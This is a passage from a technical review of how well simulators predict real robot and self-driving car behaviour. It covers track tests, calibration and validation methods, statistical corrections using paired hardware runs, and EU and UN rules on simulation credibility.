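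They also fitted the model to three of the manoeuvres and tested it on the fourth, holding out each in turn. The model contained the held-out measurements for the single and ordinary double lane changes, but not for the fast double lane change or the slalom. Data from gentle manoeuvres therefore did not support a claim about more demanding ones, even in the same car at the same speed.

The project's robotics study tested a model of pedestrians, not of the robot. The model assumed that people walk at no more than 2 m/s and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². In video of a Zurich street, the model contained 19,843 of 20,084 short trajectories, or 98.8%. It failed on 229 because people moved too fast and on 12 because they turned too sharply. Hartung and colleagues conclude that the model suits places where people only walk, but they had chosen the acceleration limit from the same video. The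 robot itself ran only in simulation, so the study provides no evidence about its real brakes. The project's two other case studies, on a small electric car and a wind turbine, compared simple models with detailed simulators.

### A pedestrian on a test track

In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues call the two kinds of simulator error false alarms, where a controller fails in simulation but works on the machine, and false confidence, where it passes in simulation but fails on the machine.

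In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a Lincoln car running the self-driving software Apollo, first in simulation and then on a track. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitated in the road, and its centre had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's centre. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests broke this rule. The researchers chose seven test cases to run on the track with a dummy: two that were unsafe in simulation (F), three that were safe but close to unsafe cases (M) and two that were surrounded by safe cases (S).

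| Test case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Three of the eight runs expected to be unsafe were safe, and one of the 15 expected to be safe was unsafe. One F1 run ended in a collision with the dummy after the software had failed to detect it for at least a second.

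The M3 failure shows how large a margin a pass in this simulator needs. M3 passed in simulation by 5.85 − 2.5 = 3.35 m. SPEC, the largest margin by which a model passes a test that the machine fails, is therefore at least 3.35 m. Only S2 has a larger margin.

Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again with the pedestrian timings measured on the track, to separate simulator error from differences in the test set-up. With one second counted as one metre, the average Skorokhod distance between track and simulation was between 5 and 11 for each run. They accept that this is too large for a guarantee about the simulation to hold for the car. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed, by 1.1 to 3.7 on average. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came either from Apollo or from its asynchronous connection to the simulator.

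### Learned controllers on hardware

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the same obstacle courses in simulation and with a small physical car. One driving system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into commands. The other used a depth sensor to find obstacles and a conventional planner to avoid them. In mixed-reality tests, they added simulated objects to the real car's sensor data.

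| Failed runs | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Planner, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For the same neural network, the simulator overstated failures on one course and understated them on another, so no single safety factor could correct it. Using the real car with simulated images did not help the network on the hard course, which suggests that the images were the cause. The samples are small, and a controller that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing five tests in a row.

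When the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real car, and the average distance between the simulated and real trajectories fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m. In open loop, with the same recorded throttle commands, the simulated car travelled about 30% further than the real one, and its left turns were much too tight. But with feedback, the controller corrected most of these errors.

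A simulation that matches the hardware on one quantity may not match it on others. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The controller reportedly succeeded 90% of the time under its training conditions, but it passed only 195 of 1,152 simulated trials with other settings, weather and starting states. The researchers then made two runs with a real Mini Cooper.

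| | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Average of accepted simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.55 | 4.88 | 17.0 |
| Peak roll angle | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The real car was slower, which explains part of the difference in acceleration. But the simulated car cornered harder, so it should have leaned more than the real one, and it leaned only about a tenth as much. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. The simulator may be good enough to predict whether the car turns round, but a proof about rollover should not rely on it.

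A formally verified controller can still be unstable on hardware. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), only verified controllers went on to tests on a real cart with a balancing pole, and the one trained by standard deep reinforcement learning was severely unstable at 100 commands per second. *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025) reports a neural controller that settled quickly in simulation but kept the real system oscillating at about 5 Hz. A version trained with a restriction on its gain behaved almost identically in simulation and on the real system.

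Some hardware runs don't yield a measured distance between the model and the machine. The humanoid robots in *AGILE* (2026) completed all five of their tasks, but without motion capture the researchers could judge the transfer from simulation only qualitatively. Such a demonstration shows that the controller can work, but it gives no value of δ to compare with a margin.

### Choosing the test cases

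To support a statistical conformance bound, engineers should draw test cases at random from the conditions in which the machine will work. They should fix the controller, the model and the number of runs beforehand, and keep every valid result. The sample-size formulas for independent runs then apply. Engineers should also simulate each hardware run using the inputs the machine actually received. On the track, for instance, a person started the dummy by hand, so its timing differed from the plan.

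Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran the real track tests and J-turns in conditions where simulation predicted success, rather than in randomly chosen ones. This is sensible when a failure could roll the car over, but such tests can reveal only cases where the simulation wrongly predicts success. None of the 957 rejected trials was repeated on the road, so some of those rejections may be false alarms.

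Skipping the cases that look safe in simulation would be worse. If the track results held for all 1,294 simulated tests, cases that were unsafe in simulation would produce unsafe runs in about 1.3% of all tests (5/8 of 2%), and cases that were safe in simulation would produce them in about 6.5% (1/15 of 98%). Most unsafe runs would then come from cases that were safe in simulation. The 6.5% rests on a single run, and the M cases were deliberately close to unsafe ones, so the true share may be much smaller, but measuring it requires testing cases that look safe.

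Targeted tests look for the worst case instead. Rausch and Oehlerking used Bayesian optimisation to search for manoeuvres in which a detailed car simulator would leave the reachable set of a simpler model. The method fits a statistical curve to the results so far and estimates the likely result and the uncertainty at every untried input. It then picks the next test where the result is likely to be bad or the uncertainty is large. Their score for each manoeuvre is 1 at the centre of the set, 0 at its edge and negative outside. The table gives the lowest scores, in hundred-thousandths.

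| Manoeuvre | Tests at extreme settings (8 or 16) | 500 random tests | 500 targeted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane change | 7.02 | 7.78 | 7.09 |
| Double lane change | 5.30 | 6.28 | 5.38 |
| Swerve | 2.74 | 3.78 | 3.29 |

The targeted search found worse cases than random testing every time, but the few tests at extreme settings, such as the widest and quickest swerve at top speed, produced even worse ones. The model was certain to contain those extreme cases because the researchers had fitted it to them. Starting at the extremes seems sensible for smooth systems like this one, but it would miss a fault in the middle of the range, such as the cart's bad rail joint.

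Chandra Shekar and colleagues also started from extreme settings and then traced the border between success and failure. Replayed on their 1,152 trials, the method needed 631 of them and found 181 of the 195 successes, but it missed two small pockets of success. Those misses do little harm, but the same search could just as easily miss a small pocket of failure.

Deciding when to stop searching is also hard. Rausch and Oehlerking propose stopping when the fitted curve gives a low probability that a random new test will fail. For the same 500 swerve tests, this probability was 50%, 1% or 0%, depending on how much they assumed results could vary between tested points. They leave open how to choose that assumption, so the figure cannot yet serve as a bound.

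A targeted search can disprove containment with a single test, and it shows engineers which part of the model to repair. The sample-size formulas don't apply to its results, because each test depends on the ones before it and bad cases are over-represented. Engineers who want both a targeted search and a statistical bound can search first, repair the model and controller, then freeze them and compute the bound from a new random set of hardware runs.

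## Calibrating a simulator and estimating real performance from it

When hardware tests show that a simulator is wrong, engineers can adjust it to fit the measurements or correct its predictions statistically instead. Both methods need hardware data, and engineers can't measure the simulator's accuracy with the same data they used to adjust it.

### Calibration and validation

Calibration means choosing a simulator's parameters to fit measurements. Validation means comparing its predictions with measurements to assess its accuracy. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008), in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, describe calibration as correcting a model and validation as only measuring how correct it is.

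Take a warehouse robot that has to stop from 2 m/s. Its simulator assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² from the moment of the stop command, so the stopping distance is v²/(2 × 4) = 0.50 m. The real robot needs 0.70 m. Engineers can calibrate the simulator by lowering the deceleration to 2.86 m/s², which gives exactly 0.70 m. That match is no evidence of accuracy, because they could have matched almost any distance this way. Tests at other speeds are more informative:

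| Speed (m/s) | Original simulator (m) | Calibrated simulator (m) | Real robot (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.40 |

At 4 m/s, calibration has turned an underestimate of 0.40 m into an overestimate of 0.40 m. The real robot does brake at 4 m/s², but only after a 0.1 s delay that the simulator leaves out.

Holding back some of the runs at 2 m/s for validation would not have revealed this, since the calibrated simulator fits those too. The validation tests have to include the conditions in which engineers will use the simulator. If they adjust it again after seeing the results at 1 and 4 m/s, those results become calibration data, and the engineers need new tests for validation.

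### Comparing one prediction with one measurement

A simulation and a measurement can disagree even if the model is perfect, because both contain other errors. In its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) separates these errors from the error of the model itself. According to Coleman's *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, the approach grew out of a US Navy research programme on whether ship designers could rely on flow simulations. But the arithmetic works for any single number that engineers can both simulate and measure.

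Let S be the simulated value and D the measured one. Their difference, E = S − D, combines the model error with three others, each of which has an estimated standard uncertainty (roughly, its typical size):

- u_num, from solving the equations approximately;
- u_input, from inputs that nobody knows exactly;
- u_D, from the measurement.

If these errors are independent, they combine to

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

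For the original simulator at 2 m/s, E = 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 m. Suppose the solver's time step contributes 0.01 m of uncertainty. The engineers know the robot's speed to within 0.04 m/s, and a speed error of that size changes the simulated distance by 0.02 m. They measured the distance to within 0.02 m. Then u_val = 0.03 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model error lies within E ± 2u_val with about 95% confidence, so this simulator underestimates the distance by 0.14 to 0.26 m.

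A cruder measurement would have made the simulator look better. If the measurement uncertainty u_D were 0.20 m, the interval would run from −0.60 to +0.20 m, which includes zero. Treating that as a pass would reward bad measurements. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the procedure estimates an error and is not a pass/fail test.

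They also stress that the result applies only at the point where the engineers made the comparison. At 4 m/s the original simulator is 0.40 m short, well outside the interval found at 2 m/s. A 2025 supplement to the standard combines many comparisons into one score, which summarises overall agreement but can hide a single bad point. For conditions without measurements, engineers can fit a curve to the errors found elsewhere. Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus (2025), in *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors*, do this for an aircraft wing section, using tests at six angles between −1° and 9° to estimate the error at 0°, 4° and 8°, which all lie between tested angles. The fitted curve is much less trustworthy beyond the range of the tests, and even within that range it can miss something as narrow as the cart's bad rail joint.

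### Comparing two distributions

If results vary from run to run, engineers can compare the whole spread of results. The area validation metric of Ferson and colleagues uses cumulative distribution curves, which give, for every value x, the fraction of results at or below x. The metric is the area between the simulator's curve F and the curve Sₙ of n measurements:

d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx.

With equally many simulated and real runs, this is simply the average difference after sorting each set. Take the furthest distance from the centre in four runs of the cart:

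| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (m) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Real (m) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Difference (m) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 |

The area is 0.12/4 = 0.03 m. It has the same units as the measurement, so it is easier to interpret than the probability gap that Wang and colleagues use to compare the same kind of curves.

Small differences in the tails of the distributions have little effect on the area. Ferson and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a serious drawback for safety. Suppose we sort 100 real and 100 simulated runs, and the first 99 match exactly, but the largest real value is 1.10 m and the largest simulated value is 0.70 m. The area is only 0.40/100 = 0.004 m, or 4 mm, even though the simulator missed a run in which the cart left the safe zone.

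The metric also ignores which result belongs to which test case. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a weather model that predicts summer temperatures in winter and winter temperatures in summer, yet gets the distribution over a year exactly right. They accept such a model if it claims to predict only the distribution, but the δ in the cart's safety proof depends on individual runs.

### A wrong parameter or a wrong equation

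The warehouse robot's extra 0.20 m of stopping distance could come from a wrong parameter in the model, if the brakes are weaker than assumed, or from a missing term in the equations, if there is a delay before braking. Both explanations fit the result at 2 m/s exactly, but at 4 m/s weak brakes would give a stopping distance of 2.80 m and a delay would give 2.40 m.

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that calibration should allow for both. In a simplified form, their model of a measurement z at speed v is

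z = η(v, θ) + δ(v) + e.

Here η is the simulator's output with parameter θ, e is measurement noise, and δ(v) is the discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best θ. This δ has a sign and varies with speed, unlike the largest distance between trajectories. Engineers state in advance how uncertain they are about θ and how large and smooth they expect δ to be. They then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about θ and δ using the measurements.

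Suppose uncertainty about the brakes gives the predicted stopping distance at 2 m/s a prior standard deviation of about 0.1 m, and the discrepancy has a prior standard deviation of about 0.2 m. If measurement noise is negligible, Bayes' rule divides the 0.20 m gap in proportion to the variances, 0.01 and 0.04 m², attributing 0.04 m to the brakes and 0.16 m to the discrepancy.

In the simulator, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the 0.04 m becomes 0.16 m at 4 m/s and the predicted distance is 2.16 m. If the engineers treat the discrepancy at 4 m/s as independent of the one at 2 m/s, and again expect it to be about 0.2 m, the 95% interval is roughly 1.4 to 3.0 m. This interval contains both 2.40 and 2.80 m, which is reasonable after testing at only one speed. Without a discrepancy term, the same calculation would attribute the whole gap to the brakes and predict 2.80 m with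 almost no uncertainty.

The engineers' prior assumptions alone determined how the gap was divided. The data determine only the sum of simulator and discrepancy, and a flexible enough δ(v) can compensate for almost any θ wherever there are measurements. More tests at 2 m/s would not help distinguish the explanations, but tests at 1 and 4 m/s would if the engineers also rule out a discrepancy of arbitrary shape, for instance because they know that a delay adds a distance proportional to speed.

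This matters most for predictions outside the tested conditions. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* points out that engineers know the discrepancy well only at settings where they have experiments, and that they rarely need a simulator there. A Bayesian interval can be a sensible statement of uncertainty, but a safety proof cannot use it as a worst-case bound, because the interval depends on assumptions about δ that cannot be checked against the data.

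### Estimating a success rate from paired runs

For many purposes, engineers need only an average, such as how often a robot arm will pick up an object, but measuring it on hardware is slow. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs, and most studies make far fewer.

Simulation can supply thousands of runs, but its success rates can be badly wrong. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one neural controller stacked dishes in 100% of real runs and 34% of simulated ones. The same controller put a marker away in 48% of real runs and 4% of simulated ones. The simulator ranked the controllers on each task much as the real tests did, so it could help someone choose between them, but its raw success rates were poor estimates of real performance.

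Engineers can correct such errors by running some test cases both on the robot and in the simulator. Let F be the robot's result in a test case, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let G be the simulator's result in the same case. There are n paired cases, and a very large number of further simulations gives the simulator's overall success rate, θ_G. The control-variate estimate of the real success rate is

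average of F + β(θ_G − average of G),

where both averages are over the n pairs and β is a number to be chosen.

Suppose that in 100 paired cases, the robot and simulator both succeed in 45 and both fail in 45. In five of the other 10, only the robot succeeds, and in the other five, only the simulator does. Each has a success rate of 50%, and the correlation between their results is 0.8. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The further simulations succeed 55% of the time, which suggests that the 100 paired cases were slightly harder than usual. With β = 0.8, the estimate of the robot's success rate rises from 50% to 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 54%.

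For any fixed β, the correction is zero on average, so a simulator that is consistently too pessimistic does not bias the estimate. What matters is the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. Write σ_F and σ_G for the standard deviations of the two results and ρ for their correlation. With unlimited simulations, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_F² − 2βρσ_Fσ_G + β²σ_G²)/n.

This is smallest at β = ρσ_F/σ_G, where it equals σ_F²(1 − ρ²)/n. Using N hardware runs without a simulator gives σ_F²/N. The two are equal when

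N = n/(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.8, 100 paired runs give an estimate as precise as N = 100/0.36 ≈ 278 hardware runs alone, and the standard error falls from 5 to 3 percentage points.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with only k further simulations, ρ² in this formula is multiplied by k/(n + k). The table gives the number of ordinary hardware runs equivalent to 100 paired runs.

| Correlation | 1,000 further simulations | Unlimited simulations |
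|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 239 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 557 | 1,026 |

Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method whose basic form sets β to 1. It takes the success rate from the large set of simulations and adds the rectifier, which is the average of F − G over the pairs. In the example, F − G has a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for F alone, so 100 pairs give the same precision as 250 hardware runs alone. But if F and G have equal variances and a correlation below 0.5, this version gives a less precise estimate than the hardware runs alone.

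How much control variates reduce the variance of a performance estimate depends on the correlation between real and simulated results in individual test cases. *SimFoundry* reports correlations of about 0.9, but these are between the average success rates of different controllers. A simulator can rank controllers well and still be nearly useless for estimating how well one of them works. For example, when the real and simulated success rates are 48% and 4%, the correlation between individual runs can be at most 0.21, because the simulator fails in nearly all the cases where the robot succeeds. Control variates would then reduce the variance by less than 5%.

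### Savings on cars and robots

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much these methods save. *Sim2Val* uses control variates, and *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) extends them to unpaired data. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction-powered inference in a method called SureSim.

| Quantity estimated | Method | Correlation | Target runs | Gain |
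|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections | Sim2Val | 0.995 | 138 | as precise as 807 runs |
| Quadruped's error in following a commanded velocity | Sim2Val | 0.07 | 200 | variance 0.3% lower |
| Arm placing varied objects, controller trained on one task | SureSim | 0.72 | 60 | over 25% fewer runs |
| Arm placing varied objects, general-purpose controller | SureSim | 0.59 | 60 | over 20% fewer runs |
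| The same, from three easier starting positions | SureSim | −0.05 | 60 | none |
| Latest version of a driving controller | X4Val | 0.83 | 200 | variance 38.4% lower |

The result at intersections is by far the best, probably because the simulator reconstructed the same recorded drives with the same traffic. The positions of the other vehicles largely determine how close the car comes to them. No such recording exists for a robot arm grasping an unfamiliar object, and a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the object slips.

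For the quadruped, *Sim2Val* also trained a network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but lowered the variance by only 6%, because training used 40 or 50 of the 200 paired runs. *Sim2Val* reports that matching this result without a simulator would take 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the runs used for training. About 13 extra runs would lower the variance by the same 6%.

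Badithela and colleagues built 3D models of about 120 real objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and simulated up to 2,100 others from an online collection. With the single-task controller, the width of the 90% confidence interval for its average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The theory requires the paired objects and the extra ones to come from the same distribution, but here they came from different sources. The researchers removed extra objects with no real counterpart, but if the remaining ones were still easier to grasp than the paired ones, the estimate would be too high, and more paired runs would not fix it.

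The confidence intervals usually used with control variates can be too narrow, according to the same study, because they rely on a variance estimated from the few paired runs, and that estimate can be too low. In tests where one simulator stood in for the real world, the intervals contained the true value less often as the researchers added simulations. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of runs, so they seem the better choice when the paired set is small.

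*X4Val* helps when nobody can repeat a real test in simulation. In one experiment, a robot arm stacked blocks in 100 real runs. The researchers trained a network on those runs and 5,000 simulated ones to predict success from a picture of the starting position, then applied it to 200 more pictures of real blocks. The variance fell in every version of the test, even though the researchers never matched a real run with a simulated one. The 38.4% in the table is less relevant to hardware because it comes from an experiment that used a detailed driving simulation in place of real performance.

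Better scoring can save more runs than simulation does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a comparison of two controllers that took 80 runs with pass-or-fail scoring but 18 when the researchers graded how far each run got. Engineers should try graded scoring before building a simulator for the same purpose. If they do use simulations, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends reporting how many paired real runs there were, if any. Without paired runs, they cannot tell which row of the table applies.

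### An average is not a margin

Control variates and prediction-powered inference estimate average performance, so they do not show that a safety proof about the model holds for the machine. If the cart's robustness value is 0.31 m in 99 of 100 runs and −0.69 m in the last, its average is 0.30 m, the same as the margin in the proof, even though the cart left the safe zone in the last run.

Rare failures can also make the estimate look more certain than it is. If a controller fails once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 100 paired runs contain no failure. The recorded results then have no variance, so the usual formula gives a success rate of 100% with a standard error of zero. The simple bound for independent runs better reflects the uncertainty, giving a success rate of at least 97% with 95% confidence.

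*Sim2Val* and *X4Val* both list rare, severe outcomes as future work. Engineers can use the conformal and scenario bounds to support a claim about most runs instead of the average. They need an uncertainty set that contains the machine's actual behaviour to support a claim about all runs.

### What regulators require of a simulator

Manufacturers of driverless vehicles use simulations as evidence of safety, so regulators have to decide when to believe them. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. One part of it covers the credibility of simulators. As adopted in 2022, it requires the manufacturer to

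- document the data behind the simulator and how it calibrated the parameters;
- estimate numerical errors and find the parameters that affect the results most;
- compare simulated and real results in scenarios that cover the intended conditions as fully as possible;
- estimate the uncertainty from inputs, parameters and the choice of equations, and calculate its effect on the results;
- add safety margins that reflect this uncertainty;
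- collect all this in a "simulation handbook".

These are most of the elements of V&V 20, plus a margin. Because the equations themselves may be wrong, the regulation also suggests comparing different ways of modelling the same thing. For the warehouse robot, this could have meant trying a model with a delay.

The regulation sets no numerical limit on the simulator's error. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold, and must justify them for the test's purpose. The approval authority assesses the documents and can choose whether to carry out physical tests. This flexibility is understandable, since an error that is tolerable in parking may be fatal on a motorway, but it makes the result depend heavily on how critically the authority reads the handbook.

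The validation scenarios must be sufficient to ensure that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". A manufacturer can make this plausible with physical arguments and widely spread tests, but a finite set of scenarios can't establish it. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, changing part of the annex on assessment and adding a new annex.

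On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts, a UN Regulation for approving vehicles and a Global Technical Regulation. The second takes effect through each participating country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Its adoption therefore did not by itself change the law in those countries.

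The regulation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) would require virtual, track and real-world testing. Manufacturers would also have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. Using all three kinds of test is sensible because track and road tests can expose errors in the engineers' assumptions that the simulator shares.

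Assessors also run their own confirmatory tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of the rule on these tests, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026). The explanation would allow virtual tests within the simulator's scope and capability. An assessor who uses the manufacturer's simulator can catch a careless or selective choice of scenarios, but if the simulator gives the wrong stopping distance, the assessor will get the same wrong result.
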